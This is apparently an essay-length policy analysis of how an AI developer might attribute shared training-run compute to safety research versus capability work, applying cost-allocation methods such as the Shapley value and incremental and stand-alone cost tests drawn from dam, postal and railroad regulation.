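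A safety team may also change a run that is going ahead anyway. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether filtering the pretraining text can build lasting safeguards into open-weight models. The full filtering procedure took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, which added about 0.8 percent to the 3.14 × 10²² used for a training run. Safety research should carry that 0.8 percent and none of the rest. But *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may also improve a model's performance. If it does, Dean and Larsen's rule would count even the filtering as capability compute.

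Charging dedicated runs in full still lets a developer inflate the safety figure. The developer in the worked example could train a second, identical model and reserve it for the safety team. Safety research would then bear 1,090 of 2,390 units, or 45.6 percent, though the team would learn nothing it couldn't have learned from the first model. This would be expensive, since the developer would have to spend another 1,000 units. An efficient-cost rule would also disallow the second run, because an efficient developer would have used the model it already had.

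### InstructGPT and the problem of labels

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an older case in which the added cost is easy to identify, but it is hard to say whether it counts as safety research. In 2022 the company turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. It first fine-tuned the model on answers people had written. Then it had people compare the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used the predictions as a reward for further training.

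*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the first stage and 60 for the final one. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3's pretraining, so the two fine-tuning runs added about 1.8 percent to the compute used for pretraining.

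Outside estimates can be inaccurate. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the stage based on human comparisons at about 0.2 percent of pretraining, while OpenAI's own figure for the final run works out to 1.6 percent. The gap may come from pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into that run to keep the model's scores on other tasks from falling. If so, much of the cost of this "alignment" run went to preserving capability.

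Ouyang and colleagues present the project as alignment research and conclude that alignment takes little compute compared with pretraining. They also found that the training did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size, but the 2023 analysis found little or no improvement on standard language tests. Dean and Larsen's rule gives safety research either the full 1.8 percent or nothing, depending on which result counts as a capability effect. The incremental-cost test is also uncertain, because OpenAI was selling access to these models and might have done the same training to please its customers. If so, giving up alignment research would have saved none of the 65 petaflop/s-days.

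Post-training has since come to use much more compute, and much of it is plainly capability work. Reflection AI trained Beam by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, for four weeks on about 10,500 chips, or roughly 7 million chip-hours if every chip ran throughout. The company built Beam for coding, reasoning and long tasks, reports that its capabilities kept improving as this compute increased, and describes its safety training separately. Counting all of InstructGPT's post-training as alignment work in 2022 would have misclassified at most 1.8 percent of the run, but counting all post-training that way now would produce a far larger error.

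### If every user pays only what it adds

The main objection to the incremental-only view is that applying the same rule to every activity leaves most of the total unassigned. In the worked example, capability work adds 300 units and safety research adds 90, which accounts for 390 of the 1,390 units the developer used. The other 1,000 units are the run itself, the largest item, and they count toward neither activity because each would still need the run if the other stopped.

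Dropping the unassigned run from the total makes things worse by raising safety research's share from 6.5 percent (90 of 1,390 units) to 23 percent (90 of 390). The incremental-only figure is low and hard to inflate only if the run stays in the total.

A defender of the view can reply that capability work and safety research bear the run's cost jointly. The floor also applies to groups of activities, the largest of which is everything the developer does. If capability work and safety research both stopped, the run wouldn't happen, so its cost is part of what they jointly add. This answers the complaint that the run has no cause, but it doesn't show that safety research's share should be zero, since every division of the 1,000 units passes the tests.

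A better reply is that the run should be attributed to whoever prompted it. A developer with plenty of customers would train a frontier model even without a safety team, but a safety team with 90 units of work to do would hardly have ordered a 1,000-unit run to do it. The formulas don't capture this difference, because the stand-alone cost of 1,090 is what the research would require by itself, whether or not anyone would have spent that much on it.

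This reply holds only if the developer would have trained the same model without any safety research. The best evidence would date from before the run, such as the proposal that managers approved and its reasons for the model's size. After the run, a company can easily describe the purpose in whatever way suits its report.

If safety research has a cheap alternative, the formulas can give the same answer without any evidence about motives. Suppose the safety team could have done equally good work on an open-weight model that someone else had already trained. Safety research alone would then cost 90 units, and capability work's floor would rise to 1,390 − 90 = 1,300. Passing both tests would require charging the whole run to capability work.

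The European Commission advised telephone regulators to attribute the costs that rise with traffic to all the other services first and to give termination only what was left over, so no costs went unassigned. It reasoned that the caller and the person called both benefit from a call and both help to create its costs, so a network needn't recover everything through the termination charge. An AI developer following the same approach would assign the run to capability work first and safety research last, which would put safety research at its floor and still account for every unit.

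*Mobile Termination Rates (Recommendation)* (2014), by the think tank cep, calls the Commission's method arbitrary and unsustainable. "Arbitrary" has some force, because whichever service comes last gets the low charge, and the Commission chose termination largely because high termination charges distort competition, a reason unrelated to what causes the costs. Putting safety research last could be a similar policy choice, made so that developers can't take credit for their largest run. That is a good reason to publish the incremental figure, but a weaker reason to believe that safety research has no part in the run. Analysys Mason's *Study of approaches to fixed call origination and termination charge controls* describes a broader measure available to regulators, which some call LRIC+, that adds a share of the common costs to the avoidable ones.

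## The view that safety research should carry part of the run

The benefit-based view assigns part of the run to safety research because the research depends on the finished model. The share depends on the rule for dividing the cost. In the worked example, established rules charge safety research about 250 to 760 of the 1,390 units, compared with 90 under the incremental-only view.

### The case for a share

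Capability work and safety research both benefit from the run, but equal treatment is a stronger reason for safety research to carry part of the run's cost. Either would need the whole 1,000-unit run if it were alone, so nothing about the costs justifies charging one of them everything and the other nothing.

The accounts should also be complete. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, a collection on dividing shared costs, starts from the condition that the charges add up exactly to the total. That rules out charging every category only the cost it adds, but it still allows charging the whole run to capability work. The case for charging safety research a share therefore rests mainly on equal treatment.

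Equal treatment depends on the assumption that the cost function contains all the relevant data, which Young calls "very significant." On that assumption, it doesn't matter who asked for the run or who uses the model most. Anyone who thinks the run belongs to whoever asked for it will reject the assumption, and with it the claim that the two categories are in the same position.

### Anthropic's claim that safety research needs large models

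Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence, and gives four grounds for it:

- The most serious problems might appear only in models of nearly human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.
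- Researchers need to see how their methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic adds in a footnote that access through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model, isn't enough. It considers developing the models itself necessary for interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

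The company has since made a related claim in Claude's Constitution, its statement of the character and values it wants its models to have. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from it: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. That passage is about who should lead the field, and it has less about what researchers need than the 2023 document does.

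These are claims about research strategy, not proposals to count any fraction of a pretraining run as safety compute. An accountant could also use *Core views* to support either side. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized safety research over public release, so for a while safety research was the main declared use of that run. But Anthropic also classifies the work that produces its models as "capabilities" research, which would put the run under capability work.

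Even if Anthropic is right that safety research needs the largest models, that only shows that the ceiling on safety's share of the run is high. The ceiling is 1,090 units in the worked example, and choosing a figure below it requires another rule.

### Averaging over every order

One such rule is the Shapley value, the average of a category's charges over all possible orders of joining, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. For category *i* among *n* categories,

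x_i = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [C(S) − C(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every group S that contains *i*, and |S| is the number of categories in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which *i* joins immediately after the other members of S. The second is the cost that *i* adds at that point.

With two categories there are only two orders. Safety research pays 1,090 if it joins first and 90 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is

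(1,090 + 90) / 2 = 590,

or 42.4 percent of the total. Capability work pays the other 800.

The same figure follows from a few principles, without imagining a queue. Young sets out Shapley's proof that only this method satisfies four conditions. The charges must cover the total cost. Categories in the same position must pay the same. A category that adds no cost to any group it joins must pay nothing. Dividing separate cost accounts and adding up the results must give the same charges as dividing the total. The 1,390 units consist of 300 that only capability work needs, 90 that only safety research needs, and 1,000 for the run, which both need. Under these conditions, each category pays for what only it needs, and the two split the cost of the run equally.

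Users can be treated equally and still be charged different amounts. Young applies the Shapley value to Birmingham airport in 1968–69, where the largest aircraft determined the runway it needed. Every landing pays an equal share of the cost of a runway for the smallest type of aircraft. Landings by larger types then split the extra cost of a runway for the next type equally, and so on. A runway for the Boeing 707 cost about 1.8 times as much as one for the Fokker Friendship, the smallest type, but a 707 landing pays about 33 times as much as a Friendship landing, mainly because only 22 landings that year shared the last part of the cost.

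If safety research needed only a 400-unit run, it would likewise be charged for half of those 400 units and none of the other 600. Its total charge would be 290, or 20.9 percent. Anthropic's claim affects the accounts because safety research shares more of the run when it needs a bigger model.

### How dam builders divided their costs

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency, faced a similar problem in the 1930s. Its dams served navigation, flood control and electric power at once, and the 1933 act that created it required it to allocate their costs among these purposes. The agency said it relied on judgment rather than any one formula. Joseph Ransmeier, who published a study of the allocation in 1942, compared the pure judgment method to a "trance". According to Young, Ransmeier found that the TVA had in fact used a formula and then rounded the results.

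Ransmeier also proposed that no purpose or combination of purposes should be charged more than the cost of developing it at a separate site. This applied the stand-alone ceiling to groups more than thirty years before Faulhaber's paper.

Engineers later refined the TVA's formula into the separable-costs-remaining-benefits method. Each purpose first pays its separable cost *s*, which is another name for its incremental cost. The accountant then works out the most that would be worth spending on that purpose. The Sites Reservoir Project, which applied the method to a planned reservoir in California, defines this maximum as the lesser of the purpose's benefits and the cost of a single-purpose project that would achieve the same benefits. Benefits above the cost of the alternative don't count, because people who could get the same water more cheaply elsewhere have no reason to pay more for it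 here. If *b* is the benefit, the remaining benefit of purpose *i* is

r_i = min(b_i, C(i)) − s_i.

The purposes share the rest of the cost in proportion to their remaining benefits:

x_i = s_i + (r_i / Σ r_j) × (C(N) − Σ s_j).

Young reproduces the TVA's cost data from Ransmeier's study. A project for all three purposes cost $412.6 million. The separable costs come to $190 million, which leaves $222.6 million to divide. If every purpose is worth at least its stand-alone cost, the charges in millions of dollars are:

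| Purpose | Cost alone | Separable cost | Charge by remaining benefits | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 | 45.2 | 117.5 | 117.8 |
| Flood control | 140.8 | 33.8 | 99.2 | 100.8 |
| Power | 250.1 | 111.0 | 196.0 | 194.0 |

The two methods differ by at most about $2 million for any purpose. Changing the assumed benefits has a larger effect. In a separate illustration, Young supposes that navigation is worth only $125 million. Navigation's charge under the remaining-benefits method then falls from $117.5 million to $99.7 million, and the charges for flood control and power rise by the same total.

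Young, referring to Heaney and Straffin's *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1981), also describes the method as dividing the savings from building together in proportion to how much each purpose adds to them. This version uses stand-alone costs as the limits and leaves out benefits.

The method became standard in American water planning. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1*, the Departments of the Army and the Interior and the Federal Power Commission agreed in 1954 to accept it and two other methods. Loughlin (1977), in *The efficiency and equity of cost allocation methods for multipurpose water projects*, compared the same three and found that only separable costs-remaining benefits met all three of his efficiency criteria.

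Charging each purpose its separable cost and then sharing out the remainder can still lower a purpose's charge when the total cost rises. Young takes a version of the TVA data in which the total has risen to $515 million and adds a further overrun of $3 million. Power's charge then falls by $169,000. The overrun raises all three separable costs by $3 million each, so the remainder shrinks by $6 million, and power had been paying most of it. Under the Shapley value, such an overrun never lowers a purpose's charge, but in the same data the Shapley value fails the ceiling test, because it charges navigation and power $380.1 million together when a project for those two alone would cost $378.8 million. Neither fault appears in the AI example, where adding a category never costs more when others are already present.

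In that example, safety research has a separable cost of 90 and capability work has one of 300. If each is worth at least its stand-alone cost, each has a remaining benefit of 1,000. The cost of the run is therefore split equally between them, and safety research's total share is again 590.

Suppose instead that the results of the safety research are worth only 290 units to the developer. Its remaining benefit is then 200, against 1,000 for capability work, so its share of the run is one sixth. Its total charge is 256.7, or 18.5 percent. If the research is worth only 90 units, its share of the run is zero, as under the incremental-only view. By this method, a developer can charge the whole run to capability work only if it considers its safety research worth no more than the compute that research directly uses.

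Capability work's benefit is also capped at its stand-alone cost of 1,300, even if the model earns a hundred times what it cost. Large profits therefore can't reduce safety research's part of the run to almost nothing.

### What happens when a category splits

Like the nucleolus, the Shapley value charges safety research more if interpretability and alignment count separately. Each of the three categories then pays a third of the run, or 333.3 units, and interpretability and alignment also pay 15 each for their common tools:

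- Interpretability: 333.3 + 15 + 40 = 388.3
- Alignment: 333.3 + 15 + 20 = 368.3
- Capability work: 333.3 + 300 = 633.3

Safety research's share is now 756.7 units, or 54.4 percent of the total, for the same work. The method from the dams gives almost the same result, 753.4 units.

If *k* safety categories and *m* capability categories all need the run, safety research's share of it under the Shapley value is k/(k + m). A developer could arrive at a flattering count without intending to mislead. Anthropic sorts its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (training methods that make models more helpful and honest) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). Using these three categories would assign two thirds of the run to safety research. Anthropic also lists six directions of safety research. Counting each as a category, alongside one for capabilities,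 would put safety research's charge at 947 units, or 68.1 percent, if its direct costs stayed at 90.

The same difficulty arises with much smaller bills. Young describes a mathematician whose lecture tour from Washington to New York, Boston and Chicago costs $540 in fares, and asks whether the users are the three sponsors or the individual lectures. With three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, Boston's share under the Shapley value is $105 if each sponsor counts as a user and $123 if each lecture does.

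One reply is to fix the categories before anyone knows the results. A rule might first divide the run equally between capability work and safety research, then divide safety research's half among its teams. Interpretability would be charged 305 and alignment 285, and safety research's total would stay at 590 however many teams the developer created. Someone would still have to choose the categories for the first division, and if customers counted as a third user, safety research would carry a third of the run instead of half.

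Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that such a classification should hold up when companies adjust or reframe their activities to avoid a label, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They are writing about limits on capability work, but a list of the run's users would need the same properties.

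Technical facts can determine some of the grouping. In another of Young's examples, 18 municipalities in southern Sweden considered a joint water system. Costing every possible combination would have required 262,143 estimates, so the analysts merged the municipalities into six units based on location, existing pipes and local hydrology. A developer could similarly merge teams that share tools nobody else uses. In the worked example, that would merge interpretability and alignment.

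### Valuing the research and enlarging the run

Dam planners can estimate the value of irrigation water or electricity from what people pay for it. Safety research has no such market, and its main benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster whose probability nobody knows. In Gan's model, the same approach to funding safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by 11 percentage points (from 25 to 14 percent) under one starting assumption and by 24 points (from 75 to 51 percent) under another.

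If the 11-point reduction is worth 290 units and value rises in proportion, the 24-point reduction is worth about 633 units. Safety research's charge then rises from 257 to 442 units, or from 18.5 to 31.8 percent of the total. Gan's own question doesn't require this valuation, because the model compares two sources of safety compute by the customer services each one displaces, and the choice between them doesn't depend on the starting probability.

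Asking the people involved how much they benefit from the run wouldn't necessarily help. Young's collection includes a chapter by Theodore Groves on companies whose divisions share a facility such as computers. Groves shows that no method can charge the divisions exactly the full cost, get them to report truthfully what the facility is worth to them, and lead the company to provide the right amount of it. A division that pays according to its stated benefit has reason to understate it, while a developer that wants a high safety figure has reason to exaggerate the benefit of its safety research.

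The limit on benefits makes this less serious, because an estimate of what safety research is worth affects the charge only if it is below the research's stand-alone cost. In the worked example, someone who values the research at 1,090 units and someone who values it at a million get the same charge of 590.

Enlarging the run causes a different problem, because an equal split counts half of any increase as safety research. A defender of the benefit-based view can reply that the researchers then have a more capable model to study, which may be valuable on Anthropic's four grounds, but that would justify raising the charge only as far as the value of the research rises. If that value stays at 290 units, safety research's charge by remaining benefits can never exceed 290, however large the run becomes. Doubling the run raises the charge only from 257 to 272 and lowers its share of the total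 from 18.5 to 11.4 percent.

A simpler rule divides the cost of the run in proportion to direct costs, as many companies do with overheads, and doesn't require valuing anything. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *CVP Cost Allocation Study* (2001) considered this rule for the Central Valley Project, a system of dams and canals in California. The bureau kept its existing method, noting that the proportional rule would not relate the shared costs to benefits.

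In the worked example, the proportional rule charges safety research 90/390 of the run, which brings its total to 321 units. Here is how safety research fares under each rule when someone redraws the categories or enlarges the run. Capability work is worth at least its stand-alone cost throughout:

| Rule | Safety as one category | Safety as two categories | One category, run doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
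| Shapley value | 590 (42.4%) | 757 (54.4%) | 1,090 (45.6%) |
| Remaining benefits, safety worth its stand-alone cost or more | 590 (42.4%) | 753 (54.2%) | 1,090 (45.6%) |
| Remaining benefits, safety worth 290 | 257 (18.5%) | 253 (18.2%) | 272 (11.4%) |
| Proportional to direct costs | 321 (23.1%) | 321 (23.1%) | 552 (23.1%) |

The complaints about redrawn categories and oversized runs therefore apply mainly to the rules that split the run equally. Under the third rule, splitting safety research also divides its benefits, so safety research gains nothing from the extra category. But this rule requires someone to supply the 290.

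The proportional rule has a different weakness in that it rewards waste. If inefficient code makes the safety team use 10 more units of compute, the total attributed to safety rises by 29, because the rule also assigns safety a larger share of the run.

### Reporting the run separately

A developer could make the choice of rule clear by reporting the shared run on its own line. In the example, the accounts would show 300 units for capability work, 90 for safety research and 1,000 for the run that both used. Below those figures, the developer would list any attributed share of the run and name the rule used to calculate it. Readers could then recalculate the share under another rule and see whether a high safety figure came mostly from the run.

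The records for this could come from the logs that Dean and Larsen propose. Their sample entries list the model and chip-hours for each workload, so an auditor could check whether safety researchers used a given model before the developer listed them as users of its training run. A separate line would also make it harder to count the run twice, though a legal minimum for safety research would still need a rule for dividing the run.

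## The view that only the range can be defended, and how regulators have used it

A developer that reports the run on its own line could also decline to divide it. On the range-only view, the costs in the worked example show only that safety research accounts for between 90 and 1,090 of the 1,390 units, or 6.5 to 78.4 percent. The developer would therefore publish both ends of the range instead of a single figure.

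### The case against full allocation

William Baumol, who had defended the incremental-cost test against Baseman, argued for this position with Michael Koehn and Robert Willig in the 1987 article "How Arbitrary is 'Arbitrary'?" They attacked full allocation, the practice of dividing every shared cost among a company's services by a formula, such as tonnage or revenue. In their view, the resulting figures have no economic content because nothing about the company's costs makes one formula more correct than another. The floor and the ceiling do have economic content, since each measures what a specific change in the company's activities would cost or save.

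FTI Consulting's *Testing for Cross-Subsidisation* (2016), written for Royal Mail while the British regulator Ofcom was looking into its parcel business, collects similar complaints from other economists. One, from a 1979 California Institute of Technology paper, is that full allocation can be circular. Companies often divide shared costs according to past revenue and then use the results to justify future prices. An AI developer would have the same problem if it divided the run's cost according to each team's compute budget, because outsiders want the safety share in order to judge management's decisions, including those budgets.

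The economists Brown and Sibley, whom FTI Consulting quotes, wrote in 1986 that a cross-subsidy should logically exist only when dropping a service would benefit the users of the other services. Suppose a developer charges safety research 300 units and capability work 1,090. If safety research stopped, capability work would bear 1,300 units, which is 210 more, so by Brown and Sibley's standard it is not subsidizing safety research. Safety research may still seem subsidized, because an equal split of the run would charge it 590 units, or 290 more than it bears.

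If a regulator uses full allocation to test for cross-subsidy, every service priced above its allocated cost counts as giving a subsidy, and every service priced below it counts as receiving one. A company can comply only by setting each price exactly equal to the allocated cost. FTI Consulting points out that this turns the test into a price control.

Supporters of the benefit-based view can reply that equal treatment is a good reason to choose a particular division, even if it isn't a fact about costs. That seems right, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for a rule that people have openly agreed on. But in the example, safety research's share ranges from about 250 to 760 units depending on which established rule is used, and studying the costs further wouldn't help anyone choose a rule.

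Price regulators can sometimes also choose by looking at demand. Since 2013, Swiss Post has been allowed to charge the net cost of its universal-service duty (the profit it loses by having to serve everyone) to whichever services can bear it. Haller and colleagues compared this with dividing the cost by volume, using a simulated postal company with two services, one of which loses customers much faster when its price rises. In their main case, dividing by volume led to prices of 1.11 francs for the price-sensitive service and 1.08 for the other, while the Swiss rule led to 0.89 and 1.25. Across all the cases they tried, customers were on average 4.3 percent better off under the Swiss rule, because fewer of them gave up a service they wanted.

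Safety research has no customers who would respond to a higher charge, so assigning it more of the run changes nobody's behavior and produces no welfare gain. Economists therefore can't use their usual method of picking a figure inside the range, which makes the range-only view more convincing for AI accounts than for postal prices.

### Deutsche Post's spare capacity

In 1994 the delivery company UPS complained to the European Commission that Deutsche Post was using profits from its letter monopoly to sell parcel services below cost. The Commission decided the case in 2001. Deutsche Post had a legal duty to serve everyone who posted a parcel, even at times of peak demand, so it kept a large network ready. Its commercial parcel service used the same network.

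The Commission had to decide whether the commercial service's incremental cost included any of the cost of that capacity. According to FTI Consulting, the Commission treated the cost of having the capacity as a common fixed cost and counted only the cost of using it. Deutsche Post would have had to keep the capacity even without commercial parcels, so the commercial service didn't cause that cost.

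This made the test easier to pass, but Deutsche Post failed it. For five years its revenue from the service did not cover even the cost of using the network. The Commission found that the company had engaged in predatory pricing, and Deutsche Post agreed to move its commercial parcel business into a separate company.

*Quersubventionierung und Wettbewerb im Postmarkt* (Niederprüm 2001), a German study of cross-subsidy in the postal market, contrasts the Commission's method with that of the US Postal Rate Commission, which included each service's capacity costs in that service's incremental cost. The two methods are compatible in principle, since the cost of capacity belongs in a service's floor only if the company would not keep that capacity without the service. In practice, it is hard to find out which capacity meets that condition.

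If the developer would have trained the same model to sell, safety research is in much the same position as Deutsche Post's commercial parcels. It uses something that the company would have built for another reason, so by the Commission's reasoning the floor for safety research would exclude the 1,000 units for the run. The argument is even stronger for a model in one respect, because enough extra parcels will eventually force the company to expand its delivery network, while any number of extra researchers can use the same model without the developer having to train another.

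The evidence is the weak point, because Deutsche Post's duty was set down in law, where anyone could read it, while a developer's reasons for a run are mostly in its internal plans. The incentives are also reversed. Deutsche Post gained from a low incremental cost, which made its low parcel prices look lawful, while a developer seeking credit for safety research gains from a high one. The developer therefore has a motive to deny that it would have trained the model anyway.

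The case supports the floor better than it supports the whole range. The Commission's definition of cross-subsidy, which Haller and colleagues quote, has two parts: falling below the floor and exceeding the ceiling. But the European Regulators Group for Postal Services (ERGP, 2019) notes in a report on cross-subsidy that the stand-alone-cost test had never been applied in EU competition law. These accounts are consistent if the Commission stated both parts and then based its finding on the first, as FTI Consulting describes it.

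Royal Mail's accounts also covered only one end of the range. Its cost model treated the minimum network for delivering letters six days a week as fixed, and counted only what further mail added. Royal Mail had no model of stand-alone cost, so it could not have calculated the upper end of the range that FTI Consulting recommended. FTI Consulting also advised that if Ofcom was worried about parcels priced below cost, it needed to check only the lower end. That advice matches European practice on predatory pricing, but it also suited FTI Consulting's client.

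### The hypothetical railroad

American railroad regulators have used the ceiling much more. Many coal-burning power plants can receive coal from only one railroad, so that railroad can charge them a great deal. In 1985 the Interstate Commerce Commission adopted its Coal Rate Guidelines, under which such a customer should pay no more than the stand-alone cost of its service. The Commission defined this as the cost of an efficient new railroad built to carry the traffic in question.

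The rule relies on the theory of contestable markets, which Baumol and Willig helped to develop. If an efficient competitor could enter a market freely, no customer would pay the existing company more than the competitor would need to charge. The cap is meant to give a captive customer the same protection where no competitor exists. It is based on the costs of a hypothetical efficient competitor, so waste by the existing railroad doesn't raise it. Economists call this the efficient-entrant standard.

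The customer that complains has to design the new railroad. It chooses a route and the other traffic the line would carry, since a railroad for one power plant would be far too expensive. Its consultants estimate the cost of land, earthworks, track and bridges. They also simulate trains running over the line during a busy period, to show that the plan would work and to find out how many locomotives and crews it needs. The existing railroad then challenges these estimates with its own.

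The regulator compares the revenue that the chosen traffic would bring at current rates with the cost of building and running the line, including a return for investors. If R_t is the revenue and K_t the cost in year *t*, and *r* is the cost of capital, the rates are too high when

Σ R_t / (1 + r)^t > Σ K_t / (1 + r)^t.

Since 2006 the calculation has covered ten years. It is a version of the group test, because the customer looks for a group of shipments whose combined charges exceed their stand-alone cost.

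If the customer succeeds, the regulator still has to decide whose rates should fall, because the ceiling limits only the group's total payment. The Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1996, chose to lower the rates with the highest markups over variable cost first. By law it cannot reduce a rate below 180 percent of variable cost. Economists had recommended the test as an alternative to allocation, but the regulator still needed an allocation rule to apply it.

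Bringing a full case under the test is also very expensive, at about $5 million by the Board's 2007 estimate, and can take years. That year the Board introduced cheaper, simplified methods for smaller disputes. In 2022 it adopted another procedure for small cases, in which it would choose between the two sides' final offers, but a federal appeals court struck this down in 2024. The ruling left the stand-alone-cost test and its simplified versions in place.

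In the AI version of this test, the entrant would be a safety-only developer. Calculating the compute for a given training run is far simpler than pricing a railroad, so it wouldn't cost $5 million. But railroad cases have the advantage that two well-funded opponents attack each other's estimates, and nobody has a comparable stake in challenging a developer's safety ceiling. A company that wanted a high ceiling could base its estimate on a lavish hypothetical safety laboratory with the largest possible model, and an auditor would need the efficient-entrant standard to reject it.

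### A legal share on top of the floor

US postal law keeps the floor separate from the question of a fair share. The Postal Service has a monopoly on delivering letters but competes with companies such as UPS to deliver parcels. A 2006 law, now 39 U.S.C. 3633, imposes three conditions on the competitive services. Letters and other protected services must not subsidize them. Each competitive service must cover the costs attributable to it. Together, the competitive services must also cover an "appropriate share" of the Postal Service's institutional costs, the costs that the regulator can't attribute to any particular service.

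The regulator, which the same law renamed the Postal Regulatory Commission, set the appropriate share at 5.5 percent in 2007, roughly what the competitive services had already been contributing. UPS has long wanted its rival to bear more of the shared costs and has tried to get both the floor and the share raised.

UPS argued that the regulator should attribute more of the shared costs to particular services when setting the price floor. The regulator decided to attribute only each service's incremental cost, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in 2018. The Postal Service's parcel prices could therefore meet the floor without covering most of the cost of the network that carried the parcels.

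The appropriate share has changed more. In 2019 the regulator replaced the fixed 5.5 percent with a formula that adjusts the share every year:

next year's share = this year's share × (1 + m + g).

Here *m* is the percentage change in the profit margin on competitive services, and *g* reflects how much faster or slower their revenue grew than their private rivals' revenue. Starting from 5.5 percent in 2007, the formula gave 8.8 percent for 2019. In 2020 the same appeals court sent the rule back because the regulator hadn't properly explained how it had considered costs disproportionately associated with competitive services. The regulator adopted the formula again in 2023 with a fuller explanation.

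Neither *m* nor *g* measures what causes the shared costs. The appropriate share can rise from 5.5 to 8.8 percent because parcels have become more profitable, even if the network and its costs stay the same. Congress asked the regulator for a policy judgment about fair competition, which the network's costs could not settle. A developer's costs would be equally unhelpful in deciding what share of a training run should fairly count as safety research.

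Counting even a small share of the run as safety research could still determine whether a developer complies with the law. In the worked example, safety research at its floor accounts for 6.5 percent of compute and would fall short of a legal minimum of 10 percent. If the law let the developer count 5.5 percent of the run as well, the total for safety research would rise by 55 units to 145, or 10.4 percent of compute, and the developer would comply without doing any more safety research.

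This also shows why lawmakers shouldn't copy the postal rule directly. The rule makes the Postal Service's parcels cover a minimum share of the network's cost, which protects other companies from unfairly low prices. Counting a minimum share of a training run as safety research would instead help the developer, because it would make a safety quota easier to meet. The equivalent protection would be a maximum on how much of the run the developer may count.

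### Practical substitutes for the range

Most European postal regulators don't use the range. ERGP surveyed national regulators in 2019 and based its findings on 28 replies. One regulator used full allocation, incremental cost and stand-alone cost, a second used full allocation and incremental cost, and a third used incremental cost alone. Regulators mainly reviewed how the postal company had allocated its costs.

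Such a review can find mistakes without calculating either bound. Spain's postal company had installed parcel lockers that only its commercial parcels used, but it charged part of their cost to parcels under the universal service. The regulator made it charge the whole cost to the commercial parcels. An auditor could similarly correct an AI developer that charged capability work for interpretability tools that capability work never used.

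Regulators who have to set a charge have a further reason to prefer full allocation, since they need a single figure rather than a range. According to FTI Consulting, consultants working on water charges in Scotland in 2005 called the range between incremental and stand-alone cost the conceptually correct standard, but proposed full allocation because it was feasible. FTI Consulting accepts full allocation in that case because the aim was to treat groups of customers equally in a market without competition. Niederprüm is more favorable to it generally, and recommends estimating incremental cost with activity-based costing, a form of full allocation meant to assign costs according to what causes them. Companies' ordinary accounts don't show incremental cost, so regulators need a starting point for estimating it.

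Checking every combination of the telephone company BT's services would have been impractical, so Ofcom used "distributed" bounds as a compromise. It took the incremental and stand-alone costs of a large group of services, divided each cost among the services in the group, and used the results as a floor and a ceiling for each service's price. In 2011 the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved the distributed ceiling as a first test of whether BT was overcharging.

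With distributed floors, an auditor would catch the error described earlier, in which charges of 50 units for interpretability and 30 for alignment each meet their own floor but together fall short of the group floor. If the auditor divides the 30 units for common tools equally, the distributed floors are 55 and 35. Both charges are below these floors, so the auditor can find the error without testing any pairs.

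The distributed ceilings are much stricter than the ordinary ones. Dividing safety research's stand-alone cost of 1,090 in the same way gives 555 for interpretability and 535 for alignment, compared with ordinary ceilings of 1,070 and 1,050. A developer's division could pass every original test and still exceed these ceilings. The distributed ceilings save the auditor work but reintroduce an allocation rule, so a failure should prompt a closer look, not an automatic verdict.

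Australia's ACCC built that kind of caution into its test for Australia Post. It sorts costs into direct costs, attributable costs that a service shares with some others, and costs that it can't attribute to any service. It then divides the possible charges into five bands. Applied to safety research in the worked example, with half of the run as its proportion of the unattributable costs, the bands would be:

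| Charge to safety research | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Safety research receives a subsidy |
| 60 to 90 | It may receive a subsidy |
| 90 to 590 | It neither receives nor provides one |
| 590 to 1,090 | It may provide a subsidy |
| Above 1,090 | It provides a subsidy |

The figure of 590 depends on a disputed division of the run, but exceeding it only leads to further questions, which seems a reasonable use for a contested number. A developer that charged 800 units to safety research would have to explain why, and might have a good reason.

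European law on predatory pricing considers a company's intentions when its prices fall between two measures of cost. In a 1991 ruling on the chemicals company AKZO, the European Court of Justice held that prices below average variable cost are always abusive, but that prices between average variable cost and average total cost are abusive only if the company meant to eliminate a competitor. An auditor could similarly consider a developer's reasons for a run when its safety share is well above the floor but below the ceiling.

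### Whether a range this wide is useful

The public seems to learn very little from a range of 6.5 to 78.4 percent. It doesn't show whether the developer meets a 10 percent minimum, and the developer could charge safety research ten times as much in one year as in another without leaving the range. ERGP similarly observes that where common costs are large, customers can pay very different amounts for the same product without any harmful cross-subsidy.

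The usual reply is that the width of the range is informative. A wide range means that any single figure depends mostly on how someone divided the run. In the example, the ceiling is 1,000 units above the floor, which is the size of the run, and the gap is 71.9 percentage points as a share of the total. If the run had taken only 100 units, the range would have been 18.4 to 38.8 percent, and the choice of accounting rule would have mattered much less.

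This reply is correct, but a separate line for the run would give readers the same warning. The ceiling adds something new only if safety research could have used a cheaper model. If a 400-unit run would have been enough, the ceiling would be 490 units, or 35.3 percent, and readers would learn that safety research did not need at least 600 units of the actual run.

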